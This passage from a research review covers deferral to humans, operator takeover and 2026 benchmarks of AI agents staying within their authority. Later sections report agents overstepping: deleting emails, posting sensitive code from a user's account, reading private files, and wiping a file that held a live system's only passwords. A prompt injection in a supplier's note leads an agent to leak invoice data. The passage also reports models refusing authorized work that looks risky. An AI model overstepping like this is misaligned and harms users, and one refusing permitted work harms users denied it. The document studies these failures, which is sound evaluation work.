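An agent with plenty of other work may do best to ask early, before it is stuck, because it can keep working while it waits for the person to answer. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. But a question that the agent could have settled by itself may delay another agent that needs the person. Wang and colleagues show that, for this reason, no ranking that scores each agent separately can always give the best order for helping them.

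One proposed policy calculates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. These reductions are large, but the model assumes that successful searches and human answers are always correct, and a manager who answers questions from six agents in a row may well start making mistakes. The model also assumes that the system has good estimates of the probabilities involved.

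### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection, but in practice the value of handing over a case depends on how well the person would handle it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) call the approach that accounts for this *learning to defer*. They prove that rejection with a fixed penalty is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every example.

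Their example is a program that looks for melanoma but is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. With a fixed penalty for deferring, it would pass possible cases of these to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the program should make the prediction itself despite its uncertainty. The program should also sometimes defer even when it is fairly confident, because the doctor can run further tests.

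When asking carries no penalty and all mistakes are equally bad, Mozannar and Sontag's exact rule is that the system should defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right about the case as the system's best answer. This is the basic rule with *c* set to zero and *h* varying from case to case.

A straightforward way to apply it is to train one model to do the task, train another to predict when the expert will be right, and compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag point out that some of the first model's training then goes towards cases the expert will handle anyway. They instead train a single model that treats "defer" as another possible answer, so its training can focus on the cases it will keep. The difference was large when data was scarce. In a test with 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who could recognise five of ten kinds of object, their system got 70.1% right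 and the two-model system got 62.3%.

In another test, they simulated an average human from the recorded answers of crowdworkers, which were correct about 95.2% of the time. Their method reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.1% for comparing confidence, but it passed 48% of the images to the human instead of 21%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for asking a question, which their accuracy measure does not include. If the penalty is 20 for a mistake and 0.5 for a question, the extra accuracy reduces the total penalty by about 0.25 per image, and the extra questions add about 0.14. With a smaller penalty for mistakes, the less accurate system could be better.

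Deferring can also make a system less fair. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English got flagged as offensive than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.23 for their classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.45 when the two worked together by comparing confidence. So testing the machine and the person separately can miss unfairness in the combined system.

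The experts in these tests were simulated, and their accuracy stayed fixed. Real people get tired, and may do worse once the machine takes all the easy cases. Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses experts who vary, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method that handles missing expert answers and controls how much work each expert gets.

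Timing also matters for AI agents, because they take a series of steps and may not be able to undo them, whereas an image can wait for an expert. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that deferring is most valuable before the agent commits itself, and may become less so as side effects accumulate. An agent that asks only when its uncertainty is highest may ask too late. For example, it may be fairly confident when it cancels a client meeting, and become uncertain only after finding that the client has no other free hour that month.

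### Learning the domain from feedback

The models so far leave the domain to the designers. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, let a system learn where it can work alone. For each action in each situation, it chooses among four levels of autonomy:

- a person does it;
- the system proposes it and waits for approval;
- the system does it while a person watches and can override it;
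- the system does it with nobody involved.

The system starts with a list of permitted levels of autonomy for each situation. It records approvals, refusals and overrides, uses them to predict how people will respond next time, and picks the level with the lowest expected cost. It must get a person's permission before trying a level that isn't on the list. Basich and colleagues recommend a stricter starting list where failure would have serious consequences, such as near pedestrians.

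In a simulation, a delivery robot had to cross roads and get through doors on a campus. It requested approval for 46% of its actions in the first run. By run 150, it did 87.5% of them unsupervised and left the rest to a person. It needed about 275 pieces of feedback to settle on nearly the best level of autonomy for every situation it could still reach on its route. In a second simulation, a car had to pull into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. It needed approval before pulling out, but waiting for an answer was no longer safe once it was in the oncoming lane, so a person had to either drive or be ready to override the car.

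Basich and colleagues prove that such a system eventually finds the best level of autonomy in every situation, provided that it keeps meeting every situation, people respond consistently, and people are willing to permit a path of levels leading to the best one. The first condition is hard to meet near the boundary, where situations are rare. In the car simulation and the fixed-route delivery simulation, the system never reached the best level in about 10% of all situations because it seldom or never met them.

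"Competence" here means the most efficient level of autonomy given how people respond, rather than skill, so a capable robot with a nervous supervisor has low competence. This definition is sensible for planning, since an action that somebody always overrides saves no work. But a careless supervisor who approves everything could lead the system to overestimate its domain.

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a newer proposal for AI agents, makes autonomy harder to gain than to lose. An agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. After an initial observation stage, it moves up only if there is both evidence that it performs the skill well and authorisation from a person. If quality drops, it moves down automatically. This guards against an overgenerous supervisor to some extent, provided somebody notices the drop.

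### Confidence outside the domain

Every rule in this section relies on an estimate of how likely the system is to be right. Estimates are *calibrated* if they match how often the system is right, so that it is right in 90% of the cases where its estimate is 90%. Developers can check this only on cases with known answers, and most of those come from inside the domain. Outside it, the estimates may be unreliable. For example, the eye-screening software may give a 99% estimate for a patient with some other disease, because it can give only the answers it was trained on.

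Researchers have long known about this weakness in Chow's rule. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which is rarely available in real problems. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and a separate threshold for each class works better. Separate thresholds help if the machine is, say, regularly overconfident about one kind of object, but they don't obviously help with an object that belongs to none of the classes.

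A small number of unfamiliar cases can cause a large share of a system's errors. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases, 980 inside its domain and 20 outside. It gets 99.5% of the inside cases right, so it makes 4.9 errors there on average. It recognises 14 of the 20 outside cases as unfamiliar and passes them to a person. It treats the other 6 as ordinary and gets half of them wrong, which adds 3 errors. Those 6 cases are 0.6% of the total but cause about 38% of the system's errors.

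Making the system better at its ordinary work increases that share. If it were right 99.9% of the time inside the domain, it would make about 1 error there and still make 3 outside, so three quarters of its errors would come from the 6 cases it failed to recognise.

The system may still be worth using. With the earlier costs and an infallible person, acting alone on the 980 ordinary cases is worth about 387 more than asking about all of them, and acting on the 6 unrecognised ones loses only 60. But mistakes outside the domain may be worse, since nobody has planned for them. If each mistake costs 200, the loss is 600, and asking about every case would be better.

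A separate detector can look for unfamiliar inputs by measuring how closely a case resembles the training data, regardless of how confident the system is in its answer. It also raises false alarms, which the example left out. If it stops 5% of ordinary cases, it sends 49 of them to the person along with the 14 unfamiliar ones, so nearly four in five of its questions are unnecessary. The detector is still worth having at the original costs, because the unnecessary questions waste about 19 while the 14 catches save about 140. But that saving depends on the person getting the 14 right, and someone who sees mostly false alarms may stop looking carefully.

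A detection rate also applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar input the testers tried. A detector that catches every blurred photograph may miss a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar disease. Madras and colleagues cite earlier work on how hard it is to train a model to recognize when its predictions are unreliable, particularly in rare cases, and on how people can audit such models.

A system can't detect some boundaries from its inputs. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can open push doors but not pull doors, and can't tell them apart. If a supervisor correctly approves only push doors, the answers seem random to the robot. It will learn to ask for help with all doors, which is safe but wasteful, and no detector would flag a pull door as unusual. Someone would have to give the robot a map of the push and pull doors, or a sensor that can distinguish them.

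Even a good estimate helps only if the system uses it. In tests of AI agents, *DelegationBench* (2026) found that every model stopped to ask less often when acting than when judging proposed actions.

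## Experiments on people who must take over

Asking for help is useful only if the person is ready to give it. The basic rule for asking uses a fixed value for *h*, the chance that the person makes the right choice. But automation can lower *h*, because people who rarely do a task get worse at it and stop watching closely.

### The hardest moments

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers of industrial plants and aircraft cockpits automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, mainly watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong. An emergency usually calls for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than normal, but skills fade without use. A practised operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while one who is out of practice may overshoot and send it swinging back and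 forth. The operator then can't tell whether the fault or their own handling is causing the swings.

The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over suddenly can't do that.

Watching for faults is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

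Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice. She bases this on earlier studies and experience in industrial plants, so it is more an argument than a test. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviews case studies from three fields and finds that technology has become faster and more reliable but the ironies Bainbridge described remain.

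### Better until it fails

A pooled analysis of 18 experiments tested part of Bainbridge's argument. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A machine has a higher degree of automation if it does more of a given step or also does later steps, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the situation. The analysis measured the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the degree of automation and how well people performed.

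More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (an average correlation of 0.51 across 16 experiments), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34 across nine). People also tended to have less situation awareness, or grasp of what was going on, with more automation, although that result varied a lot between experiments.

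The trade-off was sharpest when the machine went from analysing the situation to choosing what to do. The correlations at that step were 0.68 and −0.90, though the second figure comes from very few experiments. This suggests that people who may have to take over should keep making some of the decisions. An email agent that offers its manager two replies to choose from probably keeps the manager better prepared to take over than one that sends a reply and reports it afterwards.

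Part of the explanation is *automation complacency*, in which people check a reliable machine less than they should. In cars, the effect of automation depends partly on what drivers do with their free time. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers who did other tasks while the car was automated had worse situation awareness than people driving manually. But for systems that the driver has to supervise throughout, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, although some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road.

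### How long drivers take

Takeover time runs from the car's request, or from the event that requires a response, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. The average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 83 metres. Averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

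The table shows how much takeover time changed, on average, when researchers varied one thing within a study. An asterisk marks results from five or fewer studies.

| What changed | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the limit | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, not alert* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s |
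| Looking at something hands-free, such as a fixed screen | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Getting a request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| A sound or vibration, compared with a visual warning alone* | −1.41 s |

A longer takeover time isn't always worse. In one experiment, drivers braked 0.87 seconds after seeing a red stop sign. In another, where the car gave a 60-second countdown, drivers took nearly 20 seconds to take over. They could presumably have acted sooner but had no reason to. Takeover time therefore reflects both how quickly drivers can respond and how long they choose to wait.

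The averages also hide the drivers most likely to crash. Takeover times varied much more between drivers in conditions where the average was slower (a correlation of 0.82). Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions are outliers and that the 2019 analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well. By that measure, a driver who swerves after two seconds without checking the next lane counts as quick.

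### Knowing what the machine is doing

An alert, skilled person can still be wrong about which functions the machine is performing. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this problem, known as *mode confusion*, among airline pilots, whose automation has many modes and can sometimes switch between them by itself. A driver can make the same mistake by thinking the car is steering when only the cruise control is on, and so fail to steer when the road bends.

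AI agents can cause similar confusion. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve an action once or grant broader permission for a session or longer. A user who forgets granting broader permission may wait for an approval request that the agent will not send.

Drivers may also not know their system's ODD. This matters most at Level 2, where the driver has to notice the boundary, whereas a Level 3 system should issue a takeover request. Takeover experiments provide little evidence about this knowledge. Zhang and colleagues coded 18 features of each study, including the driver's age and the type of warning, but not what the driver knew about the system's limits. Of their 520 averages, 486 come from conditions with a takeover request, so they mostly measure how people respond to one.

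Drivers took over half a second faster when they could anticipate the request, for example from the traffic or the weather. This is the closest evidence on whether knowing the car's domain helps. It probably does, but the result doesn't show how many car owners know the domain.

### People who supervise AI agents

A person approving an agent's action may lack the information to see that it goes beyond what the agent was authorized to do. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows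 that the file contains the raw rows.

Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

- With a short description of the action, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests.
- With the exact details of the action, they approved 43.3%.
- With the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps as well, they approved 32.5%.
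- With the same facts rearranged around a statement of what the action would do, they approved 24.2%.

The benefit of rearranging the facts is uncertain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ranges from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People also took about twice as long with the last screen as with the first (a median of 33.2 seconds against 16.3) and approved slightly fewer of the safe requests. Hossain and colleagues hadn't preregistered the analysis and describe it as exploratory.

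Even with the best screen, people let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They might do worse at work, where unsafe requests are presumably much rarer than one in two.

People can also miss problems in finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent to write six short Python functions. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two failed a set of automatic checks, and two passed the checks but had a hidden defect. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

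Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Experienced programmers caught more defects, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom used them.

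Many participants seem to have treated a passed check as proof that the code was right. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers outside the laboratory also used test results as guarantees of correctness.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the 1 of 11 result comes from only six people.

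### Whether repeated approval dulls attention

The longest record of repeated approval comes from real software projects. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

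Yu and colleagues think reviewers got used to approving and looked less carefully. In the same projects, approvals of code written by humans fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Approval also seemed to depend more on a reviewer's experience than on the date, which counts against the idea that the agents simply improved. But reviewers gain experience over time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

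The drop in comments is also ambiguous, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on. Approval rose, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so the study does not show that approval became less justified. They acknowledge that more approvals would be reasonable if the agents had improved.

Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. These reports can't show how often automatic approval causes harm, because nobody reports the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

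*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. Approvals are therefore a weak basis for letting a system act alone in more contexts.

None of this evidence isolates repetition as the cause. An experiment could do so by varying the number of harmless requests people receive before an unsafe one and comparing how often people catch the unsafe one.

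### Do simulators exaggerate the problem?

People in a simulator know they can't get hurt, so they may respond less urgently than on a real road. Some evidence supports this. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, contrasts the 2.72-second average with an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers.

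But the drivers may explain much of the difference. Manufacturers' test drivers are usually trained and watching the road, unlike an owner who has been reading messages for half an hour. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of simulator realism, which weakens the objection a little. However, their most realistic category combined 40 moving-simulator studies with only five in real cars, so it doesn't show how the two compare.

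The problem may also be worse on the road than in simulators. A participant in an hour-long experiment expects something to happen, whereas a car owner may go months without a takeover. The loss of skill that worried Bainbridge also takes longer than one session to develop.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more broadly whether experiments on degrees of automation can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from their parts. This is a good reason not to design a car or a control room around an exact number of seconds measured in a laboratory, but it gives little reason to expect that people will be ready to take over without preparation.

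### What helps

Longer warnings help up to a point. Zhang and colleagues cite one review that considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered ten seconds adequate. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers go better when drivers have more time than they need, but worse when they have far too much, partly because an early request can seem like a false alarm. They propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a margin, which still needs testing. The car can also give a long warning only if it can detect the boundary early, as it can with the end of a motorway but not with a load falling off the truck in front.

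Attention is hard to monitor. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' gaze, heart activity, breathing and typing. None of the gaze or bodily measures reliably predicted who would catch a defect. Participants spent more of their time not typing when they caught a defect than when they missed one (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A monitor that treated typing as a sign of attention would therefore have flagged the wrong people. A camera in a car can more easily check whether the driver's eyes are open, but it can't tell whether the driver understands the situation.

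Tools that make supervision easier can have side effects. Hossain and colleagues report that an interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find an agent's errors faster but also gave them false confidence. They also cite *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), in which overseeing an agent helped people avoid manipulative websites but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

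Practice seems more promising. Drivers took control one second faster on their second attempt, although some may have been expecting it. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them their earlier results. The improvement could be due to the feedback or to practice, and their confidence matched their results no better than before. Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or giving them simulator training. Since a simulator can't include faults nobody has foreseen, the training should teach general strategies as well as set responses.

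*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating reviewers between tasks and making sure they don't benefit from the work they approve. These precautions are sensible, but so far they are only proposals.

The other option is to design the system so that nobody has to take over quickly. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable response exists and the consequences would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. A Level 4 car applies the same principle by stopping itself. It can still get bad advice from people, as when a remote assistant gave a wrong answer about a school bus.

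Hossain and colleagues tested a comparable design for AI agents. Their monitor records which data went into each file and blocks an action if it would break the user's restriction or if the record is incomplete. With one agent, it cut the rate of unsafe actions from 43.3% to 5.0% without asking anyone, but the agent also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. Like other external blocks, the monitor works only for restrictions it can check, such as "summary totals only".

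## Tests of whether AI agents stay within their authority

An AI agent can usually do much more than its principal has permitted, and often only a sentence in ordinary language marks the limit. A manager who tells an agent to "sort out my inbox" doesn't say whether that includes deleting, forwarding or replying, so the agent has to infer what it is authorized to do from the wording and the situation.

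*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented user, Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which work emails she could archive or delete. By the time the agent gives her a list, it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. The deleted messages were only promotions, so Emily loses less than the user whose inbox an agent deleted in February 2026. A test that checked only for damage would pass the agent, even though it made a decision Emily had kept for herself.

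Researchers published several tests for this kind of failure in 2026. Most put an agent in a simulated workplace, give it a harmless task, and record whether it does something the task didn't authorize.

### How AuthorizationBench works

Zhang, Li and colleagues call their test AuthorizationBench. Each of its tasks has an *authorization contract* with three parts:

$$\mathcal{A} = (I, C, O)$$

Here *I* is the principal's instruction, *C* is a list of completion criteria, and *O* is a list of actions that go beyond what the principal authorized. A run counts as complete if the agent meets at least one criterion in *C*, and as an overstep if it takes at least one action in *O*. The two are judged separately, so an agent can complete the task and overstep in the same run.

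In one task, the principal asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and lets it consult an online forum. The agent posts a reply there from the principal's account, including sensitive code, and then reports the correct fix. It completes the task but oversteps its authority, because it had permission to consult the forum but not to post in the principal's name. The post would be an overstep even if the code were worthless. Zhang and colleagues take this idea from agency law, which treats staying within the granted authority as a basic duty.

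The tasks are based on 44 real cases of agents overstepping, which the researchers found in online forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They turned each case into a task and made 242 variants by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286 tasks.

Every task contains pressure for the agent to overstep its authority. For example, the instruction may be vague about where to stop, an urgent item may appear next to the one the agent is supposed to handle, or the permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut. In 118 tasks the pressure is malicious, such as a document containing a hidden command or a forged approval.

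The agent can always take the forbidden action but never needs it to finish the task. It can also contact the principal, played by a language model that approves what is in scope, refuses what isn't, and never volunteers a warning.

Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses. A *harness* is the software that gives a model its basic instructions and carries out its tool calls. There were 24 configurations and 6,864 runs in total. Another model judged the results, and a person who checked 100 of the runs agreed with 97 of its verdicts on overstepping.

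### How often the agents overstepped

The agents overstepped their authority in 19.2% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate, 10.5%, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 had the highest, 26.6%, both at high reasoning effort in the same harness.

Across the 24 configurations, the rate at which agents completed tasks did not correlate with the rate at which they overstepped their authority. Of the completed runs, 19.1% contained an overstep. Agents also overstepped in runs they failed to complete. In one, the user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash instead searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and kept exploring until it ran out of steps.

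Overall, agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%), but some models changed in opposite directions. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less (17.0% down to 13.9%), while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more (16.2% up to 19.6%). Extra reasoning might help an agent notice a limit or find an excuse for crossing it, and these results can't distinguish between the two.

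Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents are more careful when overstepping would do harm. They compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action directly harmed anyone's safety or privacy. The agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where the action was harmful in this way and 20.8% of runs where it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Counting every run as a separate observation would make the difference look highly significant (p = 0.002), but the runs aren't independent because each pair of tasks went through all 24 configurations.

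A test that counted only harmful actions would have missed the 36.6% of all oversteps that occurred in tasks without direct harm. The results don't prove that agents ignore harm, and Gemini 3.8 Flash overstepped significantly less when harm was possible.

In 87 pairs of tasks, agents overstepped their authority more often under benign pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious pressure (17.6%), and this held for all four models. A plausible reason is that developers train models to recognise hidden commands, but a colleague's casual suggestion doesn't look like an attack. A company that defends its agents only against attackers would therefore not address the more common problem in these tests.

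Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration. An agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets. If oversteps happened at random at the overall rate of 19.2%, the figure would be about 47%. So the same agent seems to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks. That makes testing more useful, because a failure that shows up once will probably show up again, but it's bad for a user who needs one of those tasks done every week.

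More capable models may also exceed their authority. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes acted outside the permitted scope in simulations.

### Whether asking the principal helps

Agents consulted the principal before finishing in 31.8% of the AuthorizationBench runs. They overstepped their authority in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others. After adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, consulting was associated with 40% lower odds of overstepping.

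This is a correlation, so asking may not have caused the difference. Agents may ask more often on tasks where the limit is easier to see, and they would overstep less on those tasks anyway. The simulated principal also answers immediately and refuses every forbidden action the agent proposes. Real people are less reliable, as the approval experiments by Hossain and colleagues showed.

Asking early may help more than the overall figures suggest. The agent asked a question in 313 of the runs where it overstepped, but in 214 of those it asked only after first overstepping. Asking that late is of little use if the action, such as deleting emails, can't be undone. In 2,034 runs, the agent asked before any overstep, and it later overstepped in only 99 of them, or about 5%. Part of this apparent benefit comes from the comparison itself, since an agent that oversteps immediately has no chance to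 ask first.

### Vague instructions to coding agents

Coding agents are useful for studying oversteps because they often have broad access to files and live systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what these agents do when an instruction is vague. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 routine tasks, such as deleting old branches (separate versions of a project's code) or undoing a software release. Each task comes in 32 wordings that vary in how clearly they state the intended action, how precisely they identify its target, and how far the damage from a mistake would spread. The right action is the same for all 32. The agents could run commands without anyone's approval.

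Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent changed the wrong thing or did more than the task needed in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. In many of the other runs, it took no action. Among only the runs in which the agent acted, the rate was 55.8% to 67.8%, which is a better guide to how far to trust an action an agent has taken.

Vagueness about the target caused the most errors. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the agents' actions were right and went no further than necessary. This fell to 8.6% with the vaguest references, such as "the old one" when several things matched. The agents usually picked a plausible candidate from the surrounding files and acted on it. A user can prevent many of these errors by naming the exact branch or server, but almost a third of actions were wrong or excessive even with exact names.

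The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread through a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). This goes against the expected-value rule for asking, under which an agent should need more confidence when a mistake would be worse. The agents asked more questions when the target was unclear, but not when more was at stake. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which branch the user means, while danger alone doesn't.

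Agents did more than necessary in 16.0% of runs on tasks involving software releases, but in 77.2% on tasks involving shared infrastructure, where changing one setting can affect everything connected to it. Some of the models tested were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the rates for the strongest current models could be quite different.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do the requested job and then go beyond it. In one of its 500 scenarios, a user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder containing rubbish, project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted everything when running the model Sonnet 4.6.

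The software around the model, called the harness, made a large difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, a harness that stops and asks before continuing. OpenHands's advantage almost disappeared in AuthorizationBench, where its rate was 18.1%, against 19.6% and 19.7% for the other two harnesses. The studies used different tasks, models and settings, so it's hard to say why. A buyer would need to test the actual combination of model, harness and settings, since a good result for one combination is weak evidence about another.

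### Judging an action and taking it

All of these tests measure what an agent does. A simpler method is to describe an action to a model and ask whether the action should go ahead. *DelegationBench* used both methods on the same scenarios and found that the simpler one can be misleading.

Each of its 156 scenarios gives a model an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. The core of the test is 48 *matched pairs*, scenarios that are meant to be identical except for one feature. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, and the proposed action is either to move a thumbnail image to the trash, where the user could restore it for 30 days, or to delete it permanently. Other pairs change whether the user asked for the action, how serious a mistake would be, or who would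 see the result.

The ten models' choices depended most on whether the user had asked for the action. When the instruction covered only something narrower, they chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often. Making an action irreversible reduced the rate by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65. Whether other people would see the result made little difference. The figures for stakes and reversibility are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs used to measure them also changed something else.

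Pairs like these can expose a model that gives the right answers for the wrong reasons. The study includes a crude rule that asks for information or permission whenever certain words appear in the text. The study's author wrote it as a counterexample after seeing the scenarios. The rule agreed with human annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. So high agreement with annotators doesn't show that a model will change its answer when a deletion becomes permanent.

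The models then carried out 48 of the scenarios as tasks with simulated tools. All ten asked less often than when judging, but the size of the drop varied widely. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments but only 4.2% of its runs with tools, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 19.2% to 15.8%. Flash-Lite's judgments also agreed most with the annotators, so someone who chose an agent by that score would have picked one that rarely asked when carrying out tasks.

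The cause of the drop isn't clear, because the two settings differ in several ways. When a model judges an action, it sees the proposed action and a list of answers that includes asking for permission. When it works with tools, it has to come up with the action itself, and nobody mentions permission, although it can still send the user a question. Everyday use is much more like working with tools. For now, it seems safest to treat a model's judgments as evidence that it can recognise a limit, and to test separately whether it stops at one.

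### When someone writes the rules down

Models do much better when the limits are explicit. *DelegationBench* tested three of its models with written policies that settled whether to act or ask. Each model's score, the average of its accuracy on cases where it should act and on cases where it should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. The models made only six errors, all unnecessary questions. They made no mistakes on 17 further decisions from a simulated shop, where they could use tools, and never tried an unauthorized action.

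This suggests that the failures elsewhere happen more because agents have to guess the rules than because they can't follow them. But the policies covered artificial cases, and the right answer always followed from the text. Real instructions leave gaps. An agent told to "ask before deleting anything important" still has to guess what counts as important.

Qu and colleagues gave coding agents the same tasks with and without a paragraph stating what the user consented to. In an initial set of 76 scenarios, removing the paragraph raised Claude Code's overstep rate from 0.0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. In a larger set, which also varied the style of the request and the contents of the folder, the difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Stating the limits is probably worthwhile because it takes only a minute, but the size of the benefit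 is uncertain.

If a test gives an agent a list of permitted actions, the agent only has to match its plans against the list, so the test doesn't measure whether it can work out the limits itself. A company whose staff write short, casual requests would learn little from a test whose requests carefully spell out those limits.

### Refusing permitted work

A test that penalises only oversteps gives a perfect score to an agent that refuses everything. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) therefore counts both oversteps and failures to do authorized work, using workplace scenarios based on public incidents and mirror-image versions of them. According to the summary in *DelegationBench*, when models misjudged a proposed action, they held back authorized work far more often than they allowed unsafe work.

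*AgentBoundary* (2026) varies how risky an action looks independently of whether the agent has permission to take it. According to the same summary, models were good at blocking unauthorized actions but often refused authorized ones that looked risky. Such an agent might refuse to delete a customer's records even after the customer requested it and the manager approved.

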